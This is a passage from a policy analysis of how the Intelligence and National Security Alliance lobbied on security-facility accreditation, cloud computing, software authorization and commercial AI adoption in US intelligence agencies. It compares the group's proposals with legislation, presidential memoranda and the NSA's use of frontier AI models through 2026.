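
By then, Congress had chosen a more modest measure. Section 6309 of the fiscal 2026 IAA, which began in the Senate's version of the bill, gave the Director 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to produce a plan for a system to track SCIF accreditation across the IC. The plan has to explain how companies could check the status of their applications and how agencies could avoid duplicating one another's work. Such a system could show a company which agency was holding up its application, but it would not give anyone the power to overrule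 that agency.

Section 6308 required each agency to estimate the cost to the government of bringing the agency's SCIFs into line with Directive 705. These estimates should give Congress better figures than INSA has offered, though they will not include what companies spend on their own facilities.

### The 2026 letter and the next Intelligence Authorization Act

By 2026, INSA had shifted its priorities toward companies already doing classified work. The three requests it announced on May 26 do not include shared SCIFs. Accreditation disputes mostly concern companies that have a SCIF, and clearances for general counsels matter most to companies with classified contracts.

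The associations' remaining request was that intelligence agencies be allowed to take on the risk of losses that companies cannot insure. Insurance might cover a fire that destroys an ordinary satellite before delivery, but a contractor building a secret one for a fixed price may be unable to tell an insurer enough to get a policy. The request is reasonable where secrecy really is the obstacle, but it qualifies INSA's advice from 2020, when the chair of its acquisition council favored fixed-price contracts because they move risk to the contractor.

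INSA's partners included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Professional Services Council and aerospace and defense industry associations. The coalition sent identical letters to the House and Senate armed services and intelligence committees. The Professional Services Council's *PSC Joins Industry Coalition Recommending Intelligence Authorization Reforms* (2026) lists the same three requests and says the council has more than 400 member companies. The coalition therefore represented much more of the industry than INSA alone. Neither INSA's announcement nor the council's estimates the cost of the problems.

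The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) by 14 votes to 3 on May 20, six days before the associations announced the letter. The bill's section titles do not refer to any of the three requests. The committee filed its report on August 5, when the bill was on the Senate calendar, and the report's section-by-section explanation does not refer to them either.

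In the report, the Senate Intelligence Committee did support faster access for leading AI vendors and researchers. It said that quicker clearance decisions, or one-time access to particular secrets, would "dramatically enhance" the country's ability to counter foreign threats involving commercial AI. The committee wanted to exchange information about those threats, and it did not propose making it easier for the vendors to sell to intelligence agencies. It also wanted ODNI to report every year on interim clearances and other approvals that depart from the usual standards, with figures going back to 2017. Senators who want that reporting may be wary of a broad new category of clearances for company executives.

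The House committee had more time to respond, since it did not pass its bill until July 20. The committee's summary of the bill (House Intelligence Committee, 2026) includes none of the associations' requests. The bill would expand the NCSC's work with state and local governments, but the summary mentions no role for the center in accreditation. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), which covers the main provisions, does not mention the requests either. A summary can omit minor sections, and the two chambers could still add the requests when they negotiate a final law.

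## From cloud computing to commercial AI

A company that has a contract, security clearances and a secure room may still be unable to get its software onto an agency's network. INSA began to address this part of the problem in March 2012 with a paper on cloud computing, which lets organizations draw storage and processing power from a shared pool instead of keeping separate machines for each program.

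INSA's Cloud Computing Task Force consulted more than 50 specialists and policymakers from government and industry, as Trader reported in *Cloud Computing for the Intelligence Community* (2012). It advised agencies to move to the cloud mainly where this would help their mission, and to expect savings in the long term rather than immediately. It also advised them to choose the type of cloud based on how much protection the data needed. An agency might put unclassified training material on a shared commercial service, but keep the names of its informants on a private one.

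Bob Gourley, who chaired the task force, told agencies to assess how any cloud system would affect mission, cost and security before adopting it, according to Nextgov's *Intelligence analysis benefits big from cloud computing*. The advice was restrained, given that the group's leaders included an employee of Oracle, which sells computing services to the government.

The task force also rejected the idea that a cloud is less secure than a private data center with internet access. Many breaches begin with a poorly protected user device or an outside company, so agencies have to secure the whole system. The comparison is less useful for the most secret work, which agencies already keep off the public internet.

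### The IC's shared cloud

Meanwhile, the agencies' leaders ordered a shared, cloud-based system, the Intelligence Community Information Technology Enterprise (IC ITE), partly because they expected budgets to shrink. INSA's second paper on the program, *IC ITE* (Evans, Buck and colleagues, 2014), drew nine observations from four panel discussions in 2013. The agencies had already decided to build the system, and INSA was advising on how to carry out that decision.

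The panels thought the greatest risk was resistance from agencies used to running their own systems. They also worried that shared infrastructure would reduce contractors' revenue from software contracts, and that agencies might pay for each use of a program instead of buying a license for each user. If 1,000 analysts use a program licensed at $500 per person a year, the contractor earns $500,000. At $1 per use, it would earn $200,000 if each analyst opened the program 200 times a year, and $800,000 if each opened it 800 times. INSA asked the government to settle such questions and to protect companies' intellectual property. The request served INSA's contractor members, but a small company would have trouble planning around a fourfold difference in income.

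INSA wanted security controls built into the system from the start. Each piece of data would carry a tag with its classification and sharing rules, and software would compare the tag with the user's attributes. Depending on the match, the user could read a document, learn only that it existed, or see no trace of it. The 2014 paper also recommended developing more software in unclassified settings, and Hanauer made the same recommendation eight years later.

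In 2013 the CIA awarded Amazon Web Services a contract worth about $600 million for the commercial part of the shared cloud. ODNI's *Strategic Plan to Advance Cloud Computing in the Intelligence Community* (2019) then called for several commercial suppliers, to encourage competition and give agencies more choice. In November 2020 the CIA chose Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle for a successor contract, under which the five compete for individual orders.

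Evans and colleagues had thought the IC could complete the transition within five years. Almost five years later, ODNI was still trying to make the agencies' systems work together. Its plan had 38 initiatives, which ODNI acknowledged it had not yet prioritized or funded. One objective was to pay for cloud services according to use and check frequently whether suppliers' prices were reasonable.

### Authorizing software

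ODNI's plan addressed authorizations to operate. Each agency issues its own, so a product that five agencies want may go through five reviews. ODNI wanted agencies to share the evidence from their reviews, automate more of the work and reduce the requirements that only one agency imposes.

Suppose a full review takes 400 hours of staff time, and an agency that accepts another's evidence needs only 80 hours to check what is different about its own network. Five agencies would spend 720 hours if four of them accepted the first one's evidence, instead of 2,000 hours if each did a full review. But the official who signs an authorization to operate (ATO) is responsible for the risk, and may prefer to repeat a test rather than rely on another agency's.

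Frequent updates make the problem worse for AI. If a developer releases a model every three months and each review takes six, analysts will always be two releases behind.

INSA came closest to addressing this in 2014, when it recommended monitoring systems continuously instead of checking compliance periodically. That could reduce the work of reviewing each update, but the paper does not mention ATOs or estimate how long they took. Ten years later, a panel at an INSA event on AI discussed "accreditation struggles", according to INSA's *Spring Symposium* (2024). The speakers came from Amazon Web Services, Booz Allen Hamilton and two agencies. Neither INSA's memo to the incoming administration that December nor its 2025 submission on AI proposed a remedy. The CIA included faster software authorization in its 2026 overhaul.

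### Did intelligence agencies lack rules for AI?

In the 2024 memo, INSA argued that a lack of rules was slowing the adoption of AI. It said the government had "few codified principles" for using AI and that this left the country behind its adversaries. INSA asked for standards suited to operations under Title 50, the part of US law that covers intelligence activities. These standards would require good training data, secure models, rigorous testing and human oversight. INSA also recommended teaching intelligence staff about bias, malicious content and working alongside AI.

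The claim about principles is misleading. ODNI had published six AI ethics principles for the IC in July 2020, along with a longer framework of questions for staff to ask when they build, buy or use a system. The principles covered legality, transparency and accountability, objectivity, human judgment, security and scientific rigor. They were general, and INSA could fairly have said they were hard to enforce.

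That criticism applies less to the rules President Biden issued in October 2024, two months before INSA's memo. The framework accompanying his national security memorandum, NSM-25, banned some uses of AI, including producing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader. For other high-impact uses, it required realistic testing, data quality assessments and human oversight. INSA asked for much the same safeguards in its memo but mentioned neither the 2020 principles nor the 2024 framework.

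INSA's case is stronger if "codified" means written into statute, because a president can cancel a memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes how President Trump replaced NSM-25 with a new memorandum, NSPM-11, in June 2026. INSA may also be right that clear rules speed adoption, since officials are more willing to approve a system when they know what is permitted. But its memo gives no example of a project that stalled because rules were missing.

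### The 2025 proposals

In March 2025 INSA responded to a White House request for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. Its most detailed proposal was a federated registry of AI models, meaning a set of linked databases under shared standards but separate management. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A developer describes its model on a model card, a standard summary of what the model does and how it performs. It adds a record of where the training data came from and an assessment of ethical risks.
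2. A local center, or node, checks that the entry meets the shared standards. One node might handle medical models and another defense systems.
3. The models use compatible software interfaces, so that agencies and companies can connect them to other systems more easily.
4. Companies that complete at least 90% of their model cards and provide an interface qualify for faster reviews of small-business research grants. Defense contractors might get priority in some competitions.

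An agency could use the registry to find a model that another part of government had already tested. But rewarding companies for completeness is a weakness, because a company that fills in 18 of 20 fields reaches 90% even if the two blank fields are the model's error rate and known security flaws. INSA suggested tracking training data with a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. This would reveal later changes to an entry but would not show whether the original entry was true.

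The examples of nodes cover health, defense and civil infrastructure, but not intelligence. INSA did not explain how the registry would handle a classified model, whose existence might be secret. An entry in the registry would not give a model an ATO.

INSA also proposed mapping the country's AI skills by analyzing patents, academic citations and other records. The map would include a "risk propensity index" that scored people and companies on their willingness to try new things. A government score for individuals raises privacy problems that the response does not discuss.

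Public-private consortia would support inventors, publish the results of independent tests and give developers safe places to experiment with artificial or sample data. INSA suggested that it could help the consortia set research priorities. A national corps of "red teams", specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would test critical AI systems twice a year. For example, a team might test a hospital's staffing model with data from an imaginary pandemic. INSA justified these ideas mainly by comparing them with existing programs, such as the Pentagon's bounties for finding security flaws, and gave no cost estimates.

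The response says little about how an agency should buy commercial AI. Apart from the registry's incentives, the main commercial proposal covers technology the government pays to develop. The government would keep the right to use it for public purposes, and the company could sell it elsewhere. That does not help an agency that wants to buy a model already on the market. The response also doesn't discuss prices, contract terms or how often a vendor may change a model.

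### The Action Plan and Congress

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, so its ideas are difficult to trace to INSA. INSA's registry would have described AI models. The plan went further by proposing a procurement "toolbox", run by the General Services Administration, to help agencies choose among several models and obtain them. It also proposed a hackathon to test AI systems for weaknesses, which resembles INSA's red teams, and regular comparisons of AI adoption by US and foreign security agencies.

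The fiscal 2026 IAA includes model AI contract terms and measurements of technology adoption, neither of which INSA had requested in its 2024 memo or 2025 response. The act also requires the removal of certain applications from national security systems. The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 would extend that ban to products from Chinese companies on several US government lists, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

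On AI, the House's 2027 bill puts more emphasis on leadership and access, while the Senate's has more rules for how agencies use the technology.

| Provision in the 2027 bills | Chamber | Closest INSA proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer for the IC | House | None |
| More money for frontier models, the most capable ones available | House | Faster buying of AI, with no request for money |
| Guidance on AI agents | Senate | Rules for AI in intelligence work |
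| Review of AI in lethal targeting, with labels on AI output | Senate | Testing and human oversight |
| NSA test-bed for outside AI security researchers | Senate | Red teams and places to experiment |
| Fellowships at technology companies for IC staff | Senate | AI training for the workforce |

Federal News Network reported that Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence under Biden, appointed a chief AI officer, but that no statute establishes the post and it is unclear whether anyone now fills it. The Senate bill would nevertheless assign the officer work, including a review of how agencies label information that AI has produced or changed. The House Intelligence Committee says its bill would "significantly" increase funding for frontier models, but the public text gives no amount.

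AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, raise again a question about access to data from INSA's 2014 paper. An agent with broad access could combine files that the analyst using it has no right to see. Section 703 of the Senate bill would require a review of whether access controls are adequate for agents. The data tags that INSA recommended for human users could help if the agent has no more access than the person it works for.

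The Senate bill would repeal the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, which Congress created to help agencies find and adopt commercial technology. The same section would remove four other bodies, posts and programs from the National Security Act. The Senate Intelligence Committee does not explain why. Agencies could still run their own programs, but a startup would lose a possible route to several agencies at once.

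### Commercial models in the agencies

At least one agency was using a leading commercial model before the White House ordered faster adoption. By April 2026 the NSA was using Mythos Preview, then the most powerful model from the AI company Anthropic, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had moved in February to cut off Anthropic and was calling it a "supply chain risk".

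On June 5 Trump signed NSPM-11, which told agencies to buy AI faster and expand their partnerships with companies, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). The memo also directed them to protect frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries, Government Executive reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

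Less than three weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer Anthropic model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). Better contracts and quicker security reviews would not have prevented this. NSPM-11 also adds to suppliers' uncertainty. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), it tells agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy. INSA's 2024 and 2025 proposals do not cover the sudden loss of a supplier. Using several vendors, as ODNI preferred for cloud computing in 2019, would be a sensible precaution for AI too.

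In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The NSA has a leading role in a voluntary government program for testing models, and it also plans to give AI models to its analysts. In September its cybersecurity chief predicted, with no measured results to support the forecast, that AI would help analysts search large amounts of data and work "much faster" on tasks that now take days or weeks (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026).

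The agencies are also reorganizing. Collins reported that the NSA planned to start setting up a mission center for AI in October 2026 and to have its new structure fully working by January 2027. The CIA has created an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for companies. This should help newcomers that don't know whom to approach, although the companies it has already dealt with include Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX, which all had experience working with the government.

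### The case for more caution

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objects to the speed of the change. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it says NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The concern is more serious in intelligence work because someone whom a secret system wrongly marks as a threat may never learn of the mistake, and so cannot challenge it.

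Others disagree about how far policy has moved. Small Wars Journal describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order of June 2 as signs of greater caution after the administration's earlier hands-off approach to AI companies. They may disagree partly because they use different baselines, since a policy can be stricter than Trump's approach in 2025 and still looser than Biden's rules for intelligence agencies.

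The executive order told the NSA and other bodies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained that a company can't see or contest the test that decides whether its model is a "covered frontier model", according to Breaking Defense (2026). The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) raised reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. If the reports are right, outsiders will have less evidence for judging the models that agencies use. INSA had wanted its consortia to publish independent test results.

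Most of the visible caution in Congress is in the Senate bill. The bill would require ODNI to tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before agencies deploy it, and would require ODNI's research arm to study whether AI could cause a conflict to escalate by accident. These requirements could delay some projects, but they would give Congress a chance to object before a system is in use. The written dissents by Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich do not mention AI. Both senators also objected to classified activities they did not describe, so their public statements may not cover all their concerns.

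INSA's *AI Subcommittee* puts safe implementation first in its list of priorities. At the 2024 symposium, speakers said that bias in AI was inevitable, that developers should use only clean and approved data, and that analysts' trust would depend on secure models and good training. INSA itself recommended human oversight "throughout the process" in the 2024 memo, but did not specify which decisions a person should review. If an agent makes 500 database searches in an hour, an analyst who checked each one as it happened would have about seven seconds per search, so agencies will have to decide which steps need a person's approval.
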